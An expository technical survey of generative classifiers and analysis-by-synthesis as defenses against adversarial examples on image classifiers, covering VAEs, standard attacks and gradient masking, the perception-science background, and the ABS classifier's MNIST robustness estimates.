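# Analysis-by-synthesis and generative classifiers as defenses against adversarial examples

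## How a generative classifier labels an image and how it is attacked

A generative classifier labels images by modeling what the images of each class look like. Given a new image, it computes how probable that image would be as a picture of a cat, as a picture of a dog, and so on, and returns the class with the best score. A discriminative classifier, the usual kind of neural network for image recognition, learns a direct map from pixels to labels and doesn't model the images themselves. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) traces the generative approach back to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936 and attributes its later decline to the poor generative models of the time.

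Part of the renewed interest comes from adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier mislabels them. The change is often too small for a person to see, but it easily fools ordinary networks. From 2018 on, several groups proposed that a classifier built on models of the images would be harder to fool. According to *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025), the work that followed began with small models of handwritten digits and moved on to large image generators.

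### Bayes' rule and a two-pixel example

Write x for an image, as a list of pixel values, and y for a class label. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of the label given the image. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the image given the label, along with p(y), the share of each class in the data. Bayes' rule then gives the label probabilities:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

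The denominator p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all classes. It is the same for every label, so the classifier only needs to compare log p(x|y) + log p(y) across classes to pick one. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, point out that this has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary network, which turns a list of class scores into probabilities. In a generative classifier, each score is the log-probability of the image and label together. Because the form is the same, an attacker can use existing attacks on a generative classifier without modifying them.

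Suppose that images have only two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Images of class A are dark on the left and bright on the right, and scatter around (0.3, 0.7). Images of class B scatter around (0.7, 0.3). Within each class the two pixels vary independently, following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation 0.2, and the classes are equally common. For a class with mean μ the log-likelihood is

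log p(x|y) = 1.381 − ‖x − μ‖² / 0.08

where ‖x − μ‖² is the squared distance from the image to the class mean. (Log-likelihoods can be positive because p(x|y) is a density, which may exceed 1.) The image (0.4, 0.5) has squared distance 0.05 from A's mean and 0.13 from B's, which gives log-likelihoods of 0.756 and −0.244. They differ by exactly 1, so the posterior probability of A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Now an attacker brightens the left pixel by 0.1 and darkens the right one by 0.1. The two log-likelihoods trade places and the label flips to B.

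| Image (left, right) | Log-likelihood under A | Log-likelihood under B | Density p(x) | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5), original | 0.756 | −0.244 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| (0.5, 0.4), attacked | −0.244 | 0.756 | 1.46 | 0.27 |
| (0.0, 1.0), extreme | −0.869 | −10.869 | 0.21 | 0.99995 |

Being generative did not protect this classifier. With these two Gaussians, Bayes' rule reduces to a linear formula, log-odds = 10 × (right − left), which a discriminative classifier could have learned just as well. The attack also left the density p(x) unchanged, so a filter that rejects improbable images would have accepted the attacked image. The extreme image in the last row is about seven times less probable than the original, yet the classifier is almost certain of its label, because dividing by p(x) discards how well the image fits any class at all. However, the attacked image is closer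 to B's mean, and a person who knew the two classes would probably call it B too. If generative classifiers are more robust on real images, the gain must come from how well the class models match the images.

### Latent variables and the evidence lower bound

Real images have hundreds or thousands of pixels, and neighboring pixels depend on each other. Naive Bayes, the best-known generative classifier, treats the pixels as independent within a class, which is a bad description of a photograph. A latent-variable model does better by adding an unobserved vector z, a short code that might come to stand for the slant or thickness of a pen stroke. The model draws z from a simple prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian, and a neural network called the decoder turns z into a distribution over images, p(x|z). The likelihood of an image is then an average over all possible codes,

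p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

and with a neural network as decoder nobody can compute this integral exactly.

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, gets around the integral with a second network. This encoder takes an image and outputs q(z|x), a guess (typically a Gaussian) at which codes could have produced it. Kingma and Welling split the log-likelihood into two parts:

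log p(x) = ELBO + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The other part therefore never exceeds log p(x), which is why it carries the name evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Unlike log p(x) itself, it can be estimated:

ELBO = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ), with z drawn from q(z|x)

The first term measures reconstruction. With a Gaussian decoder, it equals the negative squared pixel error between the image and its decoded version, up to a constant and a scale. This is the same squared distance as in the two-pixel example, but the fixed class mean is replaced by an image that the decoder produces for each input. The second term penalizes unusual codes. For a one-number code, a guess with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 matches the prior and has no penalty, while moving its mean to 2 gives a penalty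 of 2 units of log-likelihood. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to raise the ELBO. To let gradients pass through the random draw, Kingma and Welling write the code as z = m + sε, where the encoder outputs m and s, and ε is plain noise.

A VAE can be used as a classifier by training a separate copy on each class, or feeding in the label as an extra input, and then comparing the ELBOs. The bound may be looser for one class than for another, so the class with the highest ELBO need not be the class with the highest likelihood. The encoder is also an ordinary neural network, so an attacker may only need to push the encoder for class 3 into producing a poor code, without making the 3 look like an 8. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) therefore drops the encoder at test time, and its ABS classifier searches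 for the best code directly. Among other generative models, normalizing flows compute the likelihood exactly with an invertible network, and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, approximate it using their denoising error.

### Limits on the attacker

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and how far the attacker may change the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) asks researchers to state one for every defense. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label chosen in advance. In the white-box setting, which is standard for defenses, the attacker knows the model and all its weights. This convention comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows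 the system's design.

Attacks usually limit the change using one of three distances, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) define in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. The attack on the two-pixel image had an L0 size of 2, an L2 size of 0.14 and an L-infinity size of 0.1. It changed the image more than necessary, because a change of just over 0.05 per pixel would have flipped the label, as would brightening the left pixel alone by a little more than 0.1. Carlini and Wagner treat these distances as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to a person, though none is perfect.

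Most of the experiments use two collections of small images: MNIST, which has 28-by-28 grayscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32 color photographs in ten classes such as airplane and frog. The usual L-infinity limit, written ε, is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10. Nearly every MNIST pixel is fully black or fully white, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 removes most changes smaller than 0.5. Schott and colleagues found that this alone does almost as well as the leading defense of the day. High L-infinity robustness on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defense does anything deeper than rounding. A limit can also be so large that the allowed changes alter what a person sees. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, doubted one defense from the outset because it claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST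 with 55 altered pixels, when earlier work had shown that 25 are enough to change a human's answer.

Researchers report either robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within ε, or median adversarial distance, which is the size of change at which the classifier mislabels half of the images. Finding the true worst case usually takes too much computation, so either figure is only an upper bound that a better attack can lower.

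### The attacks that recur

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from a random point inside the allowed region, repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification by optimizing misclassification and distance together and tuning the balance between them.

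Both need gradients, the rates at which the loss changes with each pixel. An attacker who sees only the output scores can estimate gradients numerically by changing pixels slightly and recording how the scores change. The boundary attack from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) needs only the final label. It starts with an image that already has a wrong label, often pure noise, and moves along the border of the wrong class while getting closer to the original image, keeping only steps that leave the label wrong.

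Attackers can use two further techniques when a defense makes gradients unreliable. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the defense unchanged in the forward pass but replaces any non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomized defenses by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed package of attacks, for routine comparisons. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the package's contents as two self-tuning versions of PGD, an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary, and Square, a query-based attack that uses no gradients.

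### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defense can defeat PGD by removing the nearby errors, or by leaving them in place and making the gradients useless for finding them. The second approach is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one leading conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

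Athalye and colleagues sort the causes into three groups: operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and long chains of computation in which gradients explode or vanish. Generative classifiers are prone to at least two of these. A VAE classifier draws random codes, a classifier that searches for its codes runs an optimization loop for each class, and a diffusion classifier adds random noise to the image many times. This doesn't prove that gradient attacks miss errors in a given model, but it makes a failed PGD run very weak evidence of robustness. The attack is faulty if random guessing finds errors that gradient attacks miss, if label-only attacks beat white-box ones, or if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.

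Researchers therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defense with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider weaker tests "of very limited utility". Even a sincere attempt at an adaptive attack may miss a defense's weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen published defenses, nearly all of which their own designers had tested adaptively, and lowered the accuracy of every one using only known techniques. They concluded that nobody could automate such work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) has since made that conclusion testable with a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can write the attacks on their own.

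One method came through the 2018 review with its claims intact. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, sets up a contest between two optimizations:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over δ within the limit of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of images with PGD and trains the network to label the attacked versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues reached 89% robust accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure has since risen considerably, and rival defenses should be compared with the current best. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust model in the standard public catalogue gets 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. It gets 93.6%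 on clean images, 5.9 points below the best undefended model.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Schott and colleagues found that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained against L-infinity attacks, could be fooled by L2 and L0 changes as small as those that fool an undefended network. Generative classifiers are supposed to avoid this weakness because they train on clean images, so their training is not tailored to any one norm.

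### Why anyone expected generative classifiers to resist

A discriminative network can lower its training loss using whatever few features happen to separate the classes, so an attacker only has to disturb those features. A generative model must account for every pixel, although this does not guarantee that every pixel affects the label. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested a related prediction about misleading backgrounds. On Waterbirds, where the scenery behind a bird usually but not always matches its species, their diffusion-based classifier scored 79.4% on the hardest group of images, against 32.2% for a standard discriminative network. This supports the idea that generative training picks up more than shortcuts, but it is not evidence about adversarial examples because, as the same paper notes, robustness to attacks and robustness to shifts in the data do not reliably go together.

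The expectation that attacked images will receive low likelihood rests on what Li, Bradshaw and Sharma call the off-manifold conjecture. Real images fill only a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays, and the conjecture is that adversarial examples lie off it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a geometric reason to find this plausible. A low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space has many directions leading off it, and a network trained only on the surface may misclassify points near it. If the conjecture is right, a good model of dogs should give a slightly altered image of a cat a very low likelihood, and the cat model should still give it a higher one.

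Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, constructed a dataset for which the conjecture fails. Its two classes are points on concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A trained network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. But when they ran PGD along the surface of the sphere, so that every candidate was a valid data point, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a typical point of the inner sphere. By comparison, no two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were closer than 1.25. They also proved that for any classifier of this data, generative or not, an error rate of 1% means the nearest error is on average no more than about 0.10 away. The spheres are artificial, and a model that fits them perfectly has no errors to find. Still, the result shows that staying on the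 manifold does not guarantee safety, and that a generative classifier with a modest error rate could be as vulnerable as any other.

Schott and colleagues also argue that generative classifiers have a design advantage over earlier defenses that use a generative model to clean the image and then pass it to an ordinary classifier. A generative classifier takes its label from the likelihoods themselves, so it has no separate, vulnerable network on top. Athalye and colleagues provide some support for this argument by cutting the accuracy of one cleaning defense, PixelDefend, to 9% on CIFAR-10. But the weakness returns if the likelihood computation contains a fragile network of its own, such as a VAE's encoder or a feature extractor placed in front of the generative model.

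## Analysis by synthesis in the study of human perception

The idea behind generative classifiers began as analysis by synthesis, a theory of how people perceive. According to this theory, a perceiver guesses what caused a sensation, generates internally what that cause would look or sound like, compares the result with the actual input, and revises the guess. People cope with image changes that fool ordinary networks, so a machine that works the same way might share some of their robustness. This argument depends on whether people really perceive this way and on which parts of the process a given machine copies.

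### From unconscious inference to speech recognition

Hermann von Helmholtz argued in an 1867 handbook of physiological optics that perception is unconscious inference. Many different scenes could produce the same pattern of light on the eye, so the visual system has to settle on a plausible cause. Analysis by synthesis adds the idea that the perceiver produces an internal match for the input, which inference alone doesn't require. *Vision as Bayesian inference* (Yuille and Kersten, 2006) lists Donald MacKay's 1956 model of human behavior among the sources of this idea.

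The name comes from speech research at MIT around 1960. The linguist Morris Halle described the model that most linguists then accepted, in which a listener cuts an utterance into segments and looks each one up in a memorized list of the acoustic properties of phonemes, the basic speech sounds. Such a list is hard to write because a phoneme sounds different depending on the speaker and the neighboring phonemes. Bell, Fujisaki and colleagues (1961), in *Reduction of Speech Spectra by Analysis-by-Synthesis Techniques*, instead estimated the resonances of the vocal tract by comparing the spectrum of recorded speech with a series of spectra that their analyzer synthesized. Stevens and Halle reported using the method on the TX-0, an early MIT computer, to measure the resonances that distinguish vowels.

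Halle and Stevens (1962), in *Speech recognition*, extended the method from resonances to whole sequences of phonemes. Their loop has four steps:

1. A rough preliminary analysis of the signal suggests a candidate sequence.
2. Internal rules, of the kind a speaker would use, generate the sound pattern for that sequence.
3. A comparator measures the mismatch between this pattern and the signal.
4. A control unit uses the mismatch to choose the next candidate, and the loop ends with the best match.

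Without the first, bottom-up step, the system would have to try a huge number of sequences. In *Models of Phonetic Recognition III*, Zue later expanded this step by sorting the sounds into broad phonetic categories and using these to look up possible words. Ulric Neisser's 1967 textbook *Cognitive Psychology* applied analysis by synthesis to perception in general, including vision.

### The loop in vision

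Two later contributions shaped the visual version of analysis by synthesis. Ulf Grenander's pattern theory described mathematically how simple templates combine and deform to produce images, and treated recognition as reversing that process. In 1992, David Mumford proposed that the brain carries out analysis by synthesis in a loop, using the two-way connections between its areas. Higher areas send predictions down, and lower areas send back whatever the predictions miss.

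Yuille and Kersten illustrate the loop with an image of a letter. An edge detector finds short edges, and grouping rules join those that line up or run parallel. The resulting bars could belong to an E, an F or just a set of parallel bars, so the system proposes all three, each with a probability. It then generates the features that each proposal predicts and compares them with the image. The system chooses the F because it accounts for almost all of the image's features. If one proposal is strong enough from the start, the system may accept it without this check.

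For photographs, they describe an algorithm that searches for the best description W of an image I. The description divides the image into regions and gives each one a type, such as face, text or texture, along with an outline and other parameters. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a new description W′ and accepts it with probability

min( 1, [ p(W′|I) q(W′→W) ] / [ p(W|I) q(W→W′) ] )

Fast discriminative detectors determine q, the probability of proposing a particular change. The generative model determines p(W|I), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(I|W) p(W). In one photograph, the detectors proposed a face in the bark of a tree, and the generative model rejected it because another explanation fitted the pixels better. This kind of correction would be useful when an attacker has fooled the detectors.

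Yuille and Kersten stress, however, that Bayesian inference does not require analysis by synthesis. A brain could infer the causes of an image very well without generating an image itself. Evidence that people reason well about causes is therefore not enough to show that they use analysis by synthesis.

### Digit models and the Helmholtz machine

The clearest early precursor of the classifiers in this field is the recognizer in *Using generative models for handwritten digit recognition* (Revow, Williams and Hinton, 1996). It has one generative model per digit, fits all ten to each image, and finds which one explains the image best. The ABS classifier takes the same approach with variational autoencoders.

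Each model is a flexible curve with at most eight control points, which have preferred "home" positions. To generate a digit, the model shifts the points a little, then moves, scales, rotates or slants the whole curve, and places "beads" along it. Each bead is a small Gaussian cloud that scatters ink. A separate noise process adds stray ink anywhere in the image. To recognize a digit, the program looks for the settings that minimize a total cost:

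E = E_fit + E_def

E_def = ½ (X − H)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (X − H) + constant

E_fit = − Σ_k w_k log P_k, with P_k = π/N + (1 − π) × (average bead density at pixel k)

X holds the positions of the control points, H holds their home positions, and Σ describes how the points usually vary. E_fit sums over the inked pixels, with weights w_k that keep the total amount of ink the same for every image. N is the number of pixels, and π is the share of ink that comes from noise. E_def plays the same role as the penalty on unusual codes in a VAE, and E_fit the same role as the reconstruction error.

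The search starts with a few beads, wide enough to respond to distant ink. The program calculates how responsible each bead is for each inked pixel, then moves the control points toward the ink, while a deformation penalty pulls them back toward their home positions. It next accounts for as much of the change as it can through the position, size and slant of the whole digit, which are not penalized during the fit. As the fit improves, the beads become smaller and more numerous. On an image of a 3, the model for 5 found what Revow and colleagues call a "creative explanation", but it had to bend so far that the deformation penalty ruled it out.

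The best version made 1.50% errors on 2,213 well-segmented digits and 3.14% on a larger set that included badly segmented ones. On the larger set it beat seven of the eight individual classifiers in an earlier comparison; the best of the eight had 2.99% errors. A small discriminatively trained network made the final decision from seven measures for each digit model, rather than from the generative cost alone. One measure penalized beads lying on blank paper, since E_fit ignores blank pixels. The program was about a hundred times slower than practical recognizers, taking 1.1 seconds per digit model and processing about 5.5 images a minute.

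In *Recognizing Handwritten Digits Using Mixtures of Linear Models*, Hinton, Revow and Dayan used a simpler method. They described each digit by a mixture of linear models of its pixels, one for each style of writing, and classified new images by their log-likelihoods.

The Helmholtz machine, which Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced in 1995, replaced hand-designed models with learned ones. It pairs a generative network, which turns causes into images, with a recognition network, which infers causes from images. In the "wake" phase of training, the recognition network infers the causes of real images, and the generative network learns to reproduce the images from those causes. In the "sleep" phase, the generative network generates images from known causes, and the recognition network learns to recover them. The decoder and encoder of a VAE play the same roles. When Yuille and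 Kersten reviewed the approach in 2006, researchers had applied it only to simple images.

### A test on faces

*Efficient analysis-by-synthesis in vision* (Yildirim, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2015) compared a fast form of the theory with both behavior and neural recordings. *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing* (Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues, 2020) expanded this into a much larger test. Its efficient inverse graphics network (EIG) learns to run a computer-graphics program backward. The program renders an image of a face from 404 numbers (200 for three-dimensional shape, 200 for skin texture and 4 for lighting and pose). Yildirim and colleagues generated 200,000 random faces with the program and trained a convolutional network to recover the numbers from each image. The trained network does this in a single pass, while a conventional search through the same program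 needed hundreds of steps to reach similar quality.

The main alternative they tested to EIG was VGG, a network trained to tell people apart using more than 2.5 million photographs. They compared both networks with recordings from single neurons at three successive levels of the face-processing system in three macaques, which had looked at 25 people in seven poses each. At the lowest level, responses depend mostly on pose. At the middle level, mirror-image poses produce similar responses, and at the top level the neurons respond to identity largely regardless of pose. For each level, the researchers calculated how similar the responses to each pair of images were, then expressed the pattern as a mixture of three idealized templates, one each for pose, mirror symmetry and identity. The mixing coefficients from EIG's layers correlated with those from the brain at r = 0.96, against 0.36 for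 VGG. The difference is large, but each correlation rests on only nine coefficients, three for each level. It measures whether the network passes through the same broad stages as the brain, and is little guide to how well the network predicts any one neuron.

In the human experiments, people judged whether two faces shown in succession belonged to the same person. The first experiment varied pose and lighting, the second used gray, sculpture-like faces for the second image, and the third used flat, distorted textures. People were right 66%, 64% and 61% of the time. EIG's similarity scores correlated with the share of people answering "same" at r = 0.71, 0.62 and 0.55. A VGG network tuned on the same number of synthetic faces did about as well in the first experiment but significantly worse in the other two. EIG had an advantage, though, because it could weight shape and texture separately,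 and the researchers set that weight for each experiment to maximize EIG's accuracy.

EIG also reproduced the hollow-face illusion, in which a mask seen from the inside looks like a normal face lit from the wrong direction. Yildirim and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary network trained to estimate lighting or depth might show the same effect.

A newer experiment supports both inverse graphics and discriminative training as models of human face perception. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, trained six networks with the same architecture on different tasks and compared them with the judgments of 864 people, who ranked pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. All six did about equally well on randomly chosen frontal faces from a graphics program, so the researchers also generated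 pairs on which the networks disagreed as much as possible. Across all conditions, three networks tied for the best match to human judgments: one trained to invert a graphics program, one trained to identify people in photographs, and one trained to sort photographs into object categories. On photorealistic faces, the two discriminative networks matched people best. No network matched human judgments as closely as the agreement between people would allow.

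Both studies also tested VAEs, the type of model used in the first robust generative classifiers. The VAEs that Yildirim and colleagues compared with macaque brains did not reproduce the full pattern of responses. Guo and colleagues found that a VAE trained on photographs did well on synthetic faces but worse overall than the three best models, perhaps because reconstructing pixels forces a network to store details that matter little to people. Evidence for inverse graphics in the brain therefore does not by itself show that VAEs process images as people do.

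### Speed and the evidence from the brain

The most common objection to analysis by synthesis is that people recognize things too fast for it. Humans and monkeys extract a good deal of information about faces and objects within 150 milliseconds, which leaves time for little more than one pass through the visual system. Yuille and Kersten reply that strong bottom-up proposals can produce a percept before any checking begins, and that this checking matters mainly for ambiguous images.

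A second reply to the objection about speed is amortized inference, in which a network learns during training to map images directly to their causes and then infers them in one pass. Revow and colleagues had already doubled their recognizer's speed by training a network to predict where the control points should start. EIG leaves out the search altogether. It needs the graphics program to make its training images, but once trained it never renders a face to compare with the input. Its match with the brain therefore supports the view that the brain represents causes such as shape and texture, but leaves open whether the brain checks those causes by synthesis. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that generative models might still refine a percept in hard cases, such as dim light or heavy occlusion.

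Direct evidence for such checking is limited. Yuille and Kersten cite a brain-imaging study in which activity in the primary visual cortex fell, and activity in a higher area rose, as people grouped local elements into a whole object. The researchers took this to mean that the higher area was explaining the input away. But other forms of feedback could produce the same drop, and it does not show that the brain generates a full image. *The bottom-up and top-down processing of faces in the human occipitotemporal cortex* (2020) reports that normal faces mainly follow a bottom-up sequence. With two-tone "Mooney" faces, which lack clear local features, one of the early face areas responded significantly later, as expected if it had to wait for feedback.

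Researchers also disagree about the macaque face areas. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* (2020) finds that ordinary networks fail to explain tuning in the middle areas, and suggests generative models with feedback as one possible remedy. In *View-tuned and view-invariant face encoding in IT cortex*, Nam, Sato and colleagues (2021) attribute both pose-dependent and pose-independent responses to pieces of natural images. This account is much simpler than one in which the brain inverts a graphics program.

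### Implications for deliberate perturbation

The theory gives a reason to expect some resistance, and the 1996 digit recognizer shows how this can work. Its noise process keeps P_k from falling below π/N, so one stray pixel can add at most log(N/π) to a model's negative log-likelihood, before weighting. With 400 pixels and π = 0.2, that is 7.6. Without the noise process, a pixel ten bead-widths from the curve would add more than 50. A stray mark far from all ten curves also adds the same amount for every model, so it does little to change their ranking. Revow and colleagues saw the benefit on a 9 with part of a neighboring digit beside it, which the correct model could fit properly only with the noise process on.

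An attacker could exploit gaps in this protection. Adding ink where the wrong model predicts it improves that model's fit. The search got stuck in a poor solution in about 1% of cases on ordinary digits, and an attacker could look for images that cause this. In the visual loop, an attack could make a wrong proposal so strong that the system skips the check, or keep the right proposal from coming up.

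An amortized network is even more vulnerable because it has no comparison step to catch its mistakes. Training it to output shape and lighting instead of a label does not by itself stop small pixel changes from altering those outputs. Later work credits inverse graphics with a different kind of robustness. *Efficient inverse graphics with a differentiable generative model* (Yilmaz, Muellner and colleagues, 2023) addresses odd viewpoints, and *Inverse Rendering Best Explains Face Perception Under Extreme Illuminations* (Egger, Siegel and colleagues) addresses harsh lighting. Both conditions occur naturally, whereas adversarial perturbations are chosen to exploit a classifier's weaknesses.

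Human robustness could have causes other than synthesis, and whether people also misread the images that fool generative classifiers is a separate experimental question. A classifier can still borrow the theory's comparison between a synthesized image and the input, provided that it makes this comparison when classifying an attacked image. Schott and colleagues kept the comparison by searching for codes at test time, and so accepted the slow inference that amortization was meant to avoid.

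## The ABS classifier: one variational autoencoder per digit

ABS (analysis by synthesis) is an MNIST classifier with ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. To label an image, it searches for the closest image that each autoencoder can generate and picks the digit with the best match. Schott and colleagues presented ABS as robust to several kinds of attack at once, although it isn't trained on attacked images. No published attack has decisively broken ABS, but none has used exact gradients.

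### Ten decoders and a search

Each VAE trains only on images of its own digit. The encoder compresses a 784-pixel image into a code of eight numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Both are small convolutional networks with four layers. Schott and colleagues tuned the length of the code until the classifier reached 99% accuracy. They also started training with ten times the normal penalty on unusual codes and lowered it to normal over 50 passes through the data.

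At test time ABS drops the encoders, which an attacker could mislead, and searches for the code directly. It also keeps the spread of the guess q(z|x) fixed, so the penalty on the code becomes half its squared length plus a constant. The score of class c is then

ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − ½‖z‖² ] + constant

Here G_c(z) is the image that the decoder for class c produces from code z, and σ is the standard deviation of the decoder's assumed pixel noise. ABS uses the single best code instead of averaging over many random ones. This avoids the average's sampling noise, but the score is no longer guaranteed to stay below the true log-likelihood.

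A search that starts from a bad code can get stuck at a mediocre copy of the image. So for each class, ABS first tries 8,000 random codes, keeps the best, and improves it with 50 steps of Adam, a common form of gradient descent. Classifying one image across all ten digits takes 80,000 candidate codes and 500 gradient steps. The code has only eight numbers, which helps because 8,000 random points cover an eight-dimensional space far better than one with hundreds of dimensions.

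Without the encoders, an attacker has to change the pixels until some wrong decoder can reconstruct the image better than the right one can. The remaining weak point is the search, because an image would get the wrong label if the search failed to find a good code for the right class, even if one existed.

### From scores to probabilities

ABS turns the ten scores into probabilities with a modified softmax:

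p(y|x) = ( exp(α ℓ_y) + η ) / Σ_c ( exp(α ℓ_c) + η )

Schott and colleagues fitted the scale α by minimizing the usual classification loss, which gave α = 440. They set the offset η to 0.000039 so that the median confidence in the predicted digit was 0.9 on clean test images.

The offset matters when an image fits no class well. Suppose one class scores much higher than the other nine, whose exponentiated scores are negligible. If the leading class has an exponentiated score of 80η, its probability is 81/90, or 0.9. At η it is 2/11, or 0.18, and as the score falls further, all ten probabilities approach 0.1. An ordinary softmax, with η = 0, would give the leading class a probability near 1 in all these cases, as the two-pixel classifier did for its extreme image. The offset keeps ABS from giving confident labels to images that look like noise. Adding the same offset to an ordinary convolutional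 network (CNN) did not help with such images.

Both α and η affect how confident ABS is but not how it ranks the classes, so an attack that flips the label would also flip it without them.

### The rounded variant

Binary ABS uses the same trained weights as ABS and differs only at test time. It sets each pixel to 0 if its brightness is below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise, then runs the same search. It also multiplies each class's score by a fixed number between 0.96 and 1.06. Schott and colleagues searched for the multipliers that gave the best accuracy on the training set, and four of the ten stayed at exactly 1. Unlike α and η, these multipliers can change the label, so Binary ABS is not purely generative. The adjustment is small, though, and was meant to raise accuracy on clean images.

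### How far an image can move before its label changes

The form of the score lets us estimate how large an L2 change ABS can tolerate on a given image. Let r be the distance from the image x to the reconstruction that the correct class's model produces from its best code z*. Let d be the distance from x to the nearest image that any wrong class's model can produce from any code. Let ε be the L2 size of the attacker's change.

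The right class can always keep its old code. Its copy stays where it was while the image moves by ε, so the distance between them grows to at most r + ε. Writing K for the code penalty ½‖z*‖², the right class's score is at least

−(r + ε)² / (2σ²) − K + constant

The image also moves at most ε closer to anything that the wrong class can draw, and no code has a penalty below zero. As long as ε is less than d, the wrong class's score is at most

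−(d − ε)² / (2σ²) + constant

The constants are equal, so the label holds if (d − ε)² − (r + ε)² is greater than 2σ²K. The left side factors into (d + r)(d − r − 2ε), and solving for ε gives

ε < (d − r) / 2 − σ²K / (d + r)

The estimate for the image is the smallest such value over the nine wrong classes, or zero if that value is negative.

If the two classes have equal divergence terms, K is zero and the estimate is half the difference between the two distances. For example, if the wrong copy is at distance 6 and the right copy is at distance 4, the estimate is 1.0, and any smaller change leaves the label the same. A nonzero penalty lowers the estimate. A typical eight-number code drawn from the prior has K = 4. If σ² were 0.25, the last term would then be 0.1 and the estimate 0.9.

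The corresponding formula in the paper, equation 8, appears to contain mistakes. The distance d should be squared, a factor of 2σ² is missing, and one divergence term has the wrong sign, so the formula adds a distance to a log-likelihood. The paper doesn't give the value of σ or make clear whether the reported figures come from the printed formula or a correct one. The reported averages over the MNIST test set are 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. Schott and colleagues cite for comparison an earlier method with a proved average of 0.48 at the same 99% accuracy. Their analogous calculation for L-infinity changes gives a median of 0.06.

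These are estimates, not certificates, because the derivation needs the true minimum distance d and the program has only the smallest distance its search found. If the search finds an 8 at distance 6 but misses one at 5.4, the safe radius in the example is 0.7, not 1.0. Such errors always make the classifier look safer than it is. Ten runs with different random seeds gave averages within about 0.005 of each other, so the search is consistent, but all ten could still miss the same small region of codes.

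The formula also assumes that ABS always finds the best code. In practice, ABS starts a new search on the attacked image and might not find z* again. The derivation also doesn't account for the rounding in Binary ABS, which can turn a tiny change in a gray pixel into a change of a full unit.

In other respects the estimate is cautious, and the real distance to the nearest error is probably larger for most images. The estimate assumes that one change can move the image directly toward the wrong copy and away from the right one, which is possible only when the two lie in opposite directions. It also assumes that the right class's original code is still its best one after the attack.

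ABS should resist changes to a few pixels for a similar reason. Pixels and decoder outputs all lie between 0 and 1, so changing one pixel can raise or lower a class's squared error by at most 1, whichever code the class uses. The gap between two classes can therefore shrink by at most 2 per pixel. In the example with distances 6 and 4 and equal penalties, the squared errors are 36 and 16, so an attacker has to change at least ten pixels to close the gap of 20. The noise process in the 1996 digit recognizer of Revow, Williams and Hinton similarly limited the effect of stray ink. An ordinary network has no such built-in limit, because later layers can amplify the effect of a single pixel.

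### The attacks

The estimates only give a lower bound on the size of a successful attack, so Schott and colleagues also looked for the smallest attacks that work. They ran many attack methods on each image and kept the smallest successful change.

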